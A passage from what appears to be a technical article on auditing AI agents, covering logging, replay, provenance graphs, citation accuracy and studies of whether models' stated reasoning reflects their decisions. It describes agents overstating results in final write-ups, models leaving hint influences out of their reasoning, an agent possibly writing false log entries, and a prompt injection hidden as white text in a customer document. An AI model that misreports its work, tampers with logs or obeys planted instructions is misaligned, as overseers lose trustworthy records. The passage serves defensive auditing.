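A later Japanese version of Google's page, *Gemini の思考*, describes the same behaviour and lists models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud's *Thinking* first says that Agent Studio users get the "full thinking process", but its instructions then describe a summary.

These summaries are a further step removed from the decision. Anthropic uses a different model to write them. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer cannot check this because the original reasoning is encrypted. Because the reasoning is hidden, a firm that relies on these models cannot fully reach FINOS's Tier 3.

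An empty reasoning field is easy to misread. On Claude models that decide when to reason, a response with no reasoning block means the model did not reason separately before answering, while a block with empty text can mean that the interface has hidden the reasoning. With Gemini, the summary may also be empty because the request was simple. The record should therefore include the display setting and, where the provider reports it, the number of reasoning tokens. The token count shows the reader how much the summary leaves out, for example when a model used 3,000 tokens and the summary is one sentence long.

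Some readable text in a reasoning block may not be reasoning. Several recent Claude models write progress updates between tool calls, describing to the person watching what they have found and what they will do next. When summaries are switched on, the interface returns these updates in the same form as summaries of reasoning, and Anthropic notes that software cannot distinguish the two. An auditor could easily mistake a progress update for the model's reasoning.

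A company might try to get around the restriction by telling the model to write out its reasoning in the answer, but Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests to extract their internal reasoning. This is awkward for firms that follow FINOS's Tier 2, which calls for reasoning before each tool call. The fields suggested earlier for the refund agent (the policy version and its effective date) record the basis of the refund without the hidden text, so requests for them should be less likely to trigger a refusal.

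Another option is to use a model with openly available weights. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the raw chain of thought unless the request excludes it. A shop that ran such a model itself could keep all of that text, but would still have to establish whether the text reflected how the model reached its decision.

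### What an engineer can replay

With a complete record, an engineer can replay a run without calling any external systems. The replay software intercepts each tool call and returns the stored result. The refund agent then sees the same order and policies as it did in the original run, and its refund call doesn't send a second payment.

If the software also supplies the recorded model outputs, it can repeat the whole run exactly, as long as its own code contains nothing random. This helps engineers find faults in that code, such as a formatter that drops dates. But the model isn't run in this kind of replay, so they learn nothing about how it might act on the same context.

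Calling the model again may produce a different result because the model samples its output. Even a fixed seed, a number that initialises the random choices, only makes a matching response more likely, according to OpenTelemetry. Engineers have often set the temperature to zero to reduce variation, but many providers no longer allow this for every model. Anthropic's recent models accept only the default temperature, and starting with the 21 October 2026 version of its interface, any request that sets a temperature fails on every model.

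If the model makes a different tool call during replay, the recording may not contain a result for it. For example, the replayed agent might query the policy store for the date version 4 took effect, which the original agent never did. The replay software can stop and report the difference, or it can query a saved copy of the policy store. It should not invent a plausible result, because the rest of the replay would then be based on it. It also should not send an unexpected payment request to the real payment service.

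The hosted model may have changed too. Comparing the recorded model name with the new one will reveal some changes, but a provider could alter its systems without changing the name. Running an open-weight model avoids this problem because the shop can keep the exact weights. Some variation may remain even then, as the experiments at temperature zero showed.

When an agent calls tools, Anthropic requires the software to return the preceding reasoning blocks unchanged. The shop must therefore store these encrypted blocks to replay a run exactly, even though nobody there can read them. OpenAI and Google also offer modes in which the provider keeps the conversation history and the application sends only an identifier for the previous response. A shop that saved only the identifier would depend on the provider still having the history.

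The blocks also limit which parts of the input an engineer can change. On Anthropic's newest models, editing the instructions, the tool definitions or an earlier message invalidates every reasoning block after the edit, and the request may fail. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes a reasoning item if someone edits or inserts text before it. An engineer could still rerun step 4 with version 3 removed from the search results, because the model has not yet produced any reasoning after those results. To change the wording of the customer's request, the engineer would normally have to rerun the agent from the first step, because the reasoning from the following steps depends on that wording.

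An outside auditor may be unable to repeat the run. Anthropic ties the reasoning blocks of Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models to the customer's account and any linked accounts. OpenAI removes reasoning that comes from another organisation. An auditor with a copy of the trace would therefore need the shop to replay the run, or would have to replay it without the original reasoning.

### Protecting the log

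A reconstruction is only as trustworthy as its records. The hash chain described earlier exposes an altered record, as long as the shop regularly sends the latest digest somewhere its administrators cannot change it. If the shop sends one every hour, a dishonest administrator has at most an hour to rewrite a record undetected.

Deleting the newest records is harder to spot because the shorter chain is still valid. The shop can number its records and send the latest number along with the digest. If the last number sent was 10,000, an auditor who receives only 9,990 records can see that ten are missing.

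A chain can also reveal information from records the shop has deleted. If a deleted record contained little more than a name and an order number, someone could compute digests for likely combinations until one matched the digest that remained. The shop can prevent this by including a long random value *r* in each digest:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(rᵢ, recordᵢ))

It deletes the random value together with the record. The digest remains, so the chain stays intact, but guessing the text from the digest is no longer practical.

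None of this helps if the agent can write to the log. An agent with access to files might delete records to free up disk space, or because a document it has read contains a hidden instruction to do so. Even permission only to add records is too much, because the agent could add a false entry stating that an employee had approved the refund, and the hash chain would protect that entry like any other.

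The software around the model should write the log, using credentials that the agent's tools cannot reach. If the agent can run commands, the software should immediately send each record to another machine, because the agent might find a way to alter local files. The software should record anything the agent writes about its own actions as model output, clearly separate from what the software observed.

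If the software writes the record only after a tool has finished, a crash could leave a payment unrecorded. The refund agent's software should therefore save the context and the proposed tool call before contacting the payment service, then add the result afterwards. An engineer who found an entry without a result would know to check whether the money had gone out. When the log is unavailable, the agent can safely continue to search policies, but it should not issue refunds.

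## Tracing an output back to its data sources

A log with all these fields lists what the refund agent read and did in chronological order. Tracing the $180 payment to its sources also requires the connections between the entries. These connections make up the payment's provenance, which is the record of where data came from and what was done to it on the way to the output. Provenance forms a graph that an engineer can follow backwards from the payment to the documents behind it.

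### Provenance as a graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards consortium W3C, defines the standard vocabulary for such graphs. It has three main types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a policy document or a payment. An activity, such as a database search, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. This meaning of "agent" is broader than the usual one in this field, so the shop, the employee who wrote the returns policy and the refund agent are all agents in PROV.

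Named relations connect the nodes. For example, the search *used* a policy document, and the payment *was generated by* a call to the refund tool.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV, which predates language-model agents, with types for recording what they do. It records model calls and tool executions as activities, records prompts and responses as entities, and links each tool execution to the model calls that informed it. The researchers designed it for a metal 3D-printing system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps choose the control settings for each layer. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision could spoil the rest of the part. The resulting graph lets an engineer trace a faulty decision back to the sensor data and forward to everything it affected. The researchers demonstrated such queries on a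 workflow that imitates the planned one, but did not measure how often the queries find real faults.

For the refund, the main path through the graph looks like this:

```
payment P-99417, 180.00 USD
  generated by: issue_refund (step 4)
    used: tool call for order 58213
      generated by: model call (step 4)
        used: context e83d…
          contains: customer's request
          contains: order record, delivered 45 days earlier
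          contains: search results d5b2…
            generated by: search_policy (step 3)
              used: search query
              used: returns policy v3
              used: returns policy v4, a revision of v3
```

Both versions of the policy occupy the same position on the path to the payment. The revision link shows that version 4 came from version 3, but a shop may publish a new policy weeks before it applies. To see the fault, the engineer needs the date each version took effect, which the graph does not contain.

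PROV has no dedicated field for the effective date. Its optional generation time would record when someone finished writing version 4. The standard does allow the shop to add the effective date as a custom attribute. PROV's invalidation relation covers expiry. W3C gives the example of a happy-hour voucher that still exists after the offer has ended. Similarly, the shop can record that version 3 expired on 1 September even though the document is still in the store. PROV requires every use of an entity to come before its invalidation, so a program checking the graph could flag a search that used version 3 in November. But all these times are optional, so a graph that omits them is still valid and the program would not flag the search.

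With the dates in place, the shop can also search forwards from version 3 for every payment made since 1 September that depends on it. Some of those payments will be correct, because an agent that retrieved both versions may have applied version 4. W3C gives the similar example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint in the same activity that produced the painting, but the painting is not derived from it. Under PROV, whoever records the graph determines whether one thing was really derived from another. In the refund run, the agent could have retrieved either version of the policy without applying it.

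### What to store for each source

The search in the refund run returned two sources. A useful record of them would look like this:

| Field | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | returns-policy | returns-policy |
| Version | 3 | 4 |
| In force | until 31 August 2026 | from 1 September 2026 |
| Time of retrieval | 18 Nov 2026, 10:42:05.9 UTC | 18 Nov 2026, 10:42:05.9 UTC |
| Query | "return window after delivery" | "return window after delivery" |
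| Rank | 1 | 2 |
| Passage shown | "within 60 days of delivery" | "within 30 days of delivery" |
| Trust level | Approved internal document | Approved internal document |

The query and the rank help explain how the sources reached the agent. Here the query had no filter for current documents, and the superseded version ranked first. If the search tool had returned only one result, the agent would not have received version 4.

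Search tools often return short passages instead of whole documents. If a policy gives its effective date on the first page and the return window on the third, the model could receive the return window without the date. If only the document's identifier is stored, an engineer who opens the full document will find the date and might assume that the model saw it too.

If the source is a web page, the shop should store a copy, since the page may change or disappear. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked research agents' citations against the documents saved in the agents' logs instead of downloading the pages again, because paywalls or changing content could have produced different text.

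The trust level should reflect who can write to the source. An approved policy, a customer's message and an unknown website should be treated differently, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that agents take this into account when making decisions. A trust level would not have prevented the refund, because both versions came from the same trusted store.

### Four claims about a source

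An auditor who sees version 3 in the log might conclude that the agent paid because of it. That would skip several steps. The log may justify some claims about a source and leave others open:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Version 3 in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved the source | Raw result of the tool call | True |
| The source entered the context | Request sent to the model | True at step 4 |
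| The source supports the statement that cites it | Comparison of the statement with the source | Depends on the statement |
| The source influenced the decision | An experiment, such as removing the source and rerunning the step | Unknown |

An agent can retrieve a source that never enters the model's context. A search tool might return ten passages, and the software might pass on only five. A source can also drop out of the context before the agent makes its decision, for example through compaction, so a reviewer needs to check the request sent to the model at that step.

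Whether version 3 supports a statement depends on how the statement is worded. Version 3 does not support the agent's sentence, "the order is within the return window", but it would support "version 3 allows returns within 60 days".

PROV has no relation for support or contradiction. The framework in Wang and colleagues' survey includes both, along with a "candidate" link for when content could have passed from a source to a statement but nobody has established that the source supports the statement. Most links that software can draw automatically from a log should have this label. The survey also recommends recording how each link came about. The search software can log that it returned version 3, but whether version 3 supports a sentence is a judgement by a person or another model, and may be wrong.

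### Measuring citation accuracy

Researchers have mostly measured support in research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. A common measure is citation recall:

recall = statements that their cited sources support ÷ statements that need a citation

Suppose a report contains 20 statements that need a source. The agent cites sources for 16 of them, and the cited pages support 12. Recall is 12/20, or 60%. A measure that ignored the uncited statements would give 12/16, or 75%, so published figures are comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

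Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to the statements they accompany. The measure can be lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, instructs its judge model to count a passage as relevant if it supports some of the statement's key points.

Hirsch and colleagues measured recall for three leading open-source research systems on 20 tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often attributed invented statistics to its sources. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to another agent's notes instead of the original documents.

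*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the links cited by 14 models worked, whether the linked pages were on the right topic, and whether they supported the facts in the statements that cited them. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages could easily trust the report too much.

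Factual support fell as the models searched more. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered it from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble keeping track of which fact came from which page.

Some of the shortfall may come from the method, because the researchers' software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any that the agent had not meant it to cover. Other tests have given higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. All these studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the figures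 are a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often current agents make them.

High citation accuracy would not have prevented the refund. If the agent had written "the return window is 60 days" and cited version 3, a judge comparing the two would have marked the citation correct. To catch the error, the judge would also need to check whether version 3 was still in force.

A correct citation may not be faithful, because a model that already knows an answer can write it and then attach a passage that happens to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished the two properties and reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered each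 question from five passages and cited its sources. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a different Batman story, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

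Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. That conclusion seems too strong, because the experiment does not show how many of the original citations pointed to passages the model had not used. It does show that matching words can attract a citation, so a citation is weak evidence of what the model relied on.

### Evidence that an agent has but does not use

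At step 4 the refund agent had version 4 in its context but acted as though it did not. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in agents doing scientific work. They ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight domains, using three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. Planning the synthesis of a molecule fell between these two kinds of task.

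To study how the agents handled evidence, the researchers analysed 626 traces in which the agent wrote out its reasoning between tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the parts of each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. It then linked two parts wherever the text showed that one had informed or contradicted the other. Every tool result counted as evidence. If a result had no link to any later judgement or hypothesis, the researchers classed it as ignored.

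Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. The rate was 82% for tasks with a known procedure, 66% for synthesis planning and 60% for tasks that required hypotheses. By model, it was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Agents revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in only 26% of traces. One agent noted that a simulated spectrum ruled out its proposed molecule, then submitted that molecule anyway and attributed the mismatch to simulation errors.

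The 68% is a share of traces, and a trace counts if it has even one unused result. An agent that makes more tool calls has more chances to leave one unused. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make more calls, also had the highest rate. Routine output, such as a confirmation that a file had been saved, also counted as evidence, which could have raised the rate for procedural tasks.

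The method also depends on what the agent wrote. In the researchers' example, an agent requested a list of possible structures for a compound and received 20, including the correct one. It then tried structures one by one, and the researchers classed the list as ignored. But the agent had mentioned the list twice and said it would focus on certain candidates from it, so the list may have had some effect. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links. Their review appears to have covered the links the labelling model drew, so it would be a weaker test of whether the model missed any. A missed link could make evidence look ignored when it was not.

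The study therefore shows how often agents fail to connect evidence to a conclusion in writing more reliably than it shows how often evidence has no effect. An auditor can still apply the same idea to the refund. The log shows that the agent searched the policy store, but nothing it wrote afterwards mentions either version or the conflict between them, so the search alone is no reason to believe that the agent checked the policy.

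### Sources that a log can miss

A provenance graph can also be incomplete, because some of the information behind a decision never passes through a tool that records where it came from.

**Knowledge in the model's weights.** A model can use what it learned in training without searching for anything. According to the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents may do this even when they have documents and tools, often without making it clear in the output. If the policy search had returned nothing, the refund agent might still have written that customers have 30 days, because many shops have that rule.

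The shop can record which model it used and flag any factual statement that no source in the context supports. It can also compare the web addresses an agent cites with those its tools fetched. An address the tools never fetched may have appeared in another document, or the model may have reproduced it from its training data or made it up. The shop cannot record which training documents influenced a statement. If the context contains a matching passage, the log cannot show whether the model took the answer from that passage or from its training.

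**Memory from earlier sessions.** Some agents save notes in one run and load them in another. In August, when version 3 was still in force, the refund agent might have saved the note "customers have 60 days to return items". If the software loaded that note in November, the trace would show the note in the agent's context but not where it came from. *FAIR-A4* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Fitz-Gerald, 2026) notes that a log entry such as "IP address blocked at 14:03:12" does not show whether outdated memory influenced the action. It proposes that organisations be able to trace every output back through the agent's memory and tools to the original data. The paper illustrates this with an imagined power-grid operator and does not test it on a working system.

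To make an agent's note traceable, the software has to save the run and step, the source and its version, and a date after which someone should check the note again. It has to do this when it writes the note, because nobody can reliably add these details later. A note that combines several earlier ones is particularly hard to trace unless the software keeps links to all of them. Retention schedules cause a further problem, because the trace of a run may be deleted before the note it produced. Someone investigating the note would then know which run it came from but couldn't read the trace.

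**Summaries written by other agents.** A sub-agent's summary can hide its sources, as in the earlier example of a delegated policy search. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in research reports back through the agents that had handled the information. In AI-Q, they found mistakes in 3.8% of extracts from single documents, 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several documents, and 70.8% of sentences in the notes that another agent wrote from these results. The mistakes included missing citations as well as unsupported statements. The agents ran on different models, so the number of documents may not fully explain the differences.

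Replacing the notes with the original extracts raised AI-Q's citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 tasks, though each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. The refund agent's software could similarly attach the original policy passages to a sub-agent's answer. The sub-agent's trace would show what the summary left out, though not why. If another company runs the sub-agent, the shop may have only the final answer.

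An attacker can put instructions for AI agents in a web page, an email or a file, sometimes where people won't notice them. For example, a customer could attach a delivery note with white text on a white background saying that the shop had approved a 90-day return window. The document-reading tool would pass this text to the model with the rest of the note, and the log would show an ordinary document from a customer.

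The shop can store the original file, the text the tool extracted from it and a low trust level. An investigator can then find the planted sentence and follow the path from it to the payment. The path does not prove that the sentence caused the payment, since every refund depends on a message from a customer. The shop also cannot block payments whenever untrusted text is in the context, because it would then never pay a refund. It can instead require a particular value to come from a particular source. The code that checks a payment against the policy store would then ignore any return window the agent took from the customer's documents.

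## What an agent's stated reasons show and what they leave out

A provenance graph can show that both versions of the returns policy reached the refund agent's context, but not which of them, if either, led to the payment. The next place to look is the agent's own account, which it can give before it acts, in the tool call itself, or afterwards. The timing limits how much the account can reveal.

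### When the agent gives its reasons

The reasoning a model writes before a tool call may or may not influence the call. In the refund run, the provider encrypted this reasoning, and the only readable text is "the order is within the return window".

A rationale field is an argument of the tool call in which the model has to state its reason. The shop might define its refund tool so that a call looks like this:

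```
issue_refund
  order     58213
  amount    180.00
  reason    "within the return window"
```

A language model generates text in order. It had already written the amount when it wrote this reason, so the reason could not change the payment. Moving `reason` above `amount` would let the reason affect the amount, but the model would still have picked the refund tool first, because a tool's name normally comes before its arguments. If the shop wants a reason that could affect whether the agent pays at all, it has to ask for one before the refund call, for example in a separate tool call that records the grounds for a decision.

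Asking the agent afterwards why it made a payment starts a new model call. The model receives the conversation so far and the question, and generates an answer that fits them. It has no stored list of reasons to draw on, and its answer may be much the same guess an engineer would make from reading the trace.

Reports that agents write at the end of a task are also after-the-fact accounts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and their best result was 15% of the human technique's gain. Their write-ups overstated what they had achieved. The evaluators could tell because they had measured the results themselves, but a manager reading only the write-up could not. Similarly,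 if the refund agent told the customer in its closing message that the refund complied with current policy, the message would be evidence only of what the agent wrote.

### The planted-hint test

Nobody can tell from a stated reason alone whether it is the real one, so researchers plant an influence of their own and look for it in the model's reasoning. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

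acknowledgement rate = hint-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all hint-driven answers

Suppose a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The rate is 25%. The 60 unchanged answers don't count, because they give no sign that the hint had any effect.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the use of hints to test models' stated reasoning to Turpin and colleagues (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead of the question by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the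 model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate that the reasoning is complete.

Young ran the test on 12 models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which included a professor's opinion and leaked information about the answer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also depended on the hint. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, but they acknowledged a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

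These figures are less exact than they look, because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. According to Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Hint tests also mostly use misleading hints. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is common, an agent that correctly refused a refund because of version 4 might well not mention version 4.

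A reasoning model produces both reasoning and an answer, and they can differ in what they disclose. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 responses in which the same 12 models chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to, and searched both texts for words that refer to the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of responses, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Its reasoning mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its 819 responses, and its answers never did.

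A word search is a crude test because words it counted, such as "source" and "consistent", can easily turn up by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Some answers may also have been too short to mention anything, and a model might have picked the same wrong option without the hint. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models suppress information in their answers, but better evidence that an auditor who reads only the answer will miss a lot. When a hosted model's reasoning is hidden, the auditor may have only the answer and a summary.

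### A poker agent that did not apply its own rule

Hint tests look for an influence that the reasoning omits, so they would not detect an agent that sets out its reasoning in full and then fails to follow it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested for this fault in Texas Hold'em poker, where software can calculate a sensible action for every decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands, filling all four seats at their own table under different instructions.

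The calculation uses two numbers. Equity is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand, which the software estimated from 500 random simulations. Pot odds are the price of staying in:

pot odds = cost of calling ÷ (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, so calling is profitable in the long run for a player who wins more than one time in six. Wang's rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and call otherwise.

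Wang first compared the agents' stated decisions with their actions. Some agents had to write their conclusion on a line labelled "DECISION" before sending the action to the game. The stated decision and the action differed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. DeepSeek-Reasoner's figure covers only the 62% of responses in which it wrote the line.

Wang also tried to extract the conclusion from the agents' ordinary prose, using a program that searched for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. The program reported contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, but most of these were errors in the program. When an agent named two actions, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", the program often picked the wrong one. It found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses. An auditor who scans free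 text for contradictions could make the same mistake and wrongly conclude that an agent is inconsistent.

The larger fault was a mismatch between Haiku's reasoning and its conclusions. In a separate session of 150 hands, Haiku wrote four labelled lines for each decision: its estimate of the equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. In one logged hand, it put the equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it had just restated, it should have raised with any equity above 0.217. Haiku called instead, and added that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength".

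Haiku departed from the calculated action in 731 of 1,928 decisions. Wang could locate the error in the 653 that had all four lines. The equity estimate was off by more than 0.15 in 37.8% of these, and the hand was close to a threshold in 28.8%. In the remaining 33.4%, the inputs were plausible and the rule was right, but the decision did not follow from them. The proportions differ by model. Misapplied rules of this kind made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, while poor estimates caused just over half.

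When Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose a more cautious action than the rule called for 99.5% of the time. This is partly because every alternative to a raise is more cautious than a raise. But the equity exceeded the threshold by 0.19 on average, so trouble with close comparisons doesn't explain the errors well. Wang suspected that the model was letting vague doubts override the numbers, and told it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Stating the rule in the instructions without asking the model to show its working did not reliably help.

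The rule was in the instructions, so Haiku may have copied it without using it to decide. The remark about marginal strength might be closer to the real reason, or it might be an excuse, since it came after the decision line. The experiment can't show which. It also covers only one game and three models that are small or no longer current, and asking for labelled lines may have changed how they played.

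### Fields that software can check

The labelled lines let Wang sort hundreds of errors by cause without interpreting any prose. The shop could build on the policy-version field suggested earlier and have the refund agent fill in a similar set before it calls the refund tool:

```
days since delivery    45
policy version         4
return window          30 days
rule                   refund if days since delivery <= return window
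exception claimed      none
decision               refuse
```

Ordinary code can then make three comparisons.

| Compare | With | Fault found |
|---|---|---|
| Stated inputs | Order database and policy store | Wrong or outdated information |
| Stated decision | Result of applying the rule to the stated inputs | A conclusion that does not follow |
| Tool call | Stated decision | An action that contradicts the decision |

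In the original run, the agent would presumably have entered version 3, 60 days and "refund". The decision follows from those inputs and matches the payment, but checking the policy store would show that version 3 had expired. An agent that entered version 4, 30 days and "refund" would pass the check on inputs but fail the check on the rule, as Haiku did. An engineer would fix the search in the first case and the instructions in the second.

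If code can make all these comparisons, it can also decide the refund, and for a simple return window it should. The fields are more useful when an input needs judgement, such as whether a photograph shows the damage the customer describes. Code can check everything that follows from that judgement but not the judgement itself, so a reviewer knows which entry to examine.

The "exception claimed" field lets the agent record a reason that does not fit the rule. Without it, an agent that pays because the parcel arrived late would have to omit that reason or distort another entry to justify the payment. The shop could list the exceptions it allows and send any others to an employee.

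Fields can also expose a bad premise before later steps rely on it. An agent's written reasoning stays in its context, so later steps can use a claim such as "the order is within the return window", and the claim may also enter the agent's long-term memory. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a language model audit each step of the reasoning before the agent acts on it. The audit checks for six faults: missing assumptions, invalid preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisation. For each fault found, it records the step, the evidence and a test that a correction must pass. The agent then rewrites only the faulty part, and the audit runs again. In the refund run, the audit should report a missing assumption, namely that version 3 is still in force.

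On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the method raised a small Llama model's exact-match score from 38.3 with ordinary chain of thought to 43.7. Having several copies of a model debate the answer gave a score of 43.1, so most of the gain does not depend on this kind of audit. Because a language model does the checking, the audit can miss a fault or report one that isn't there.

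Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the available information supports it, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg require a faithful explanation to reflect what produced the decision. Reasoning could pass every check here and still be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. For example, a model could choose to pay a refund because the customer seemed upset, then fill in the fields. If the order happened to qualify, the values would be correct, and the shop would know the refund was justified but not what caused it.

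### Whether the reasoning affects the action

One way to test whether reasoning has any effect is to replace it. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with the small model Qwen3-8B on 400 choices from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Each choice was between an action from an expert's run and an alternative that a model had proposed. Qwen3-8B reasoned freely in one condition and had to choose without reasoning in another. In a third, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the alternative, as if Qwen3-8B had already written it, and let the model complete only the choice.

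They compared the original model with a version that they had trained to pick the better of two actions.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the expert's action, free reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Chose the expert's action, no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Chose the expert's action, wrong argument inserted | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong argument | 81.75% | 28.25% |

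The original model did about as well without reasoning as with it, but text in the reasoning position can still determine the model's action. When the researchers supplied the reasoning, the model usually took the action that reasoning recommended. The experiment doesn't show how often the model's own reasoning determines its action, because a model may normally write arguments for an action it already favours.

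The trained model was harder to mislead, which is an advantage if its reasoning contains a mistake, but its actions also depended less on the text that came before them. A reader of such a trace would see an argument for one action followed by a different action, with no explanation of the change.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, measured how much a model's own reasoning influences its decisions. Qwen3-8B had to decide at each point in a group conversation whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format rather than removing the argument. To isolate the argument's effect, they compared reasoning cut off halfway with filler alone. The genuine first half moved decisions back towards those the model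 made with its full reasoning, an effect they describe as modest but reliable.

They also tried to predict the decision from the model's activations. Before the reasoning began, a classifier scored 0.66 (chance is 0.5), barely better than the 0.63 it scored from the conversation's text alone. After the reasoning, it scored 0.98, so the decision in this task seems to have formed while the model was writing its reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues, however, could often predict tool calls before any reasoning. The studies used different tasks and controls, so how much an agent's reasoning contributes needs testing for each model and decision.

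### Explaining a decision and monitoring an agent

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought can mislead and are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". The hint tests support this argument, because they show fluent reasoning that leaves out the hint that changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Every explanation simplifies, as Jacovi and Goldberg also noted. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. A larger reasoning budget also made models much more likely to mention the hint, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

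The reply is more convincing for some omissions than for others. An explanation of the refund that leaves out the comparison of 45 with 60 is only incomplete. But if the customer had threatened to post a bad review and the threat had determined the decision, leaving it out would mislead the shop, whatever researchers called the omission.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) approached the dispute by separating reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model can follow a hint that simply names option C without writing anything down. If it has to decode the hint first, it may need to write out the steps. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated their experiment, which had covered only Gemini models, on 11 models from six families. One complex hint tells the model to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder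 after dividing by 4:

(23 + 3) mod 4 = 26 mod 4 = 2, which is C.

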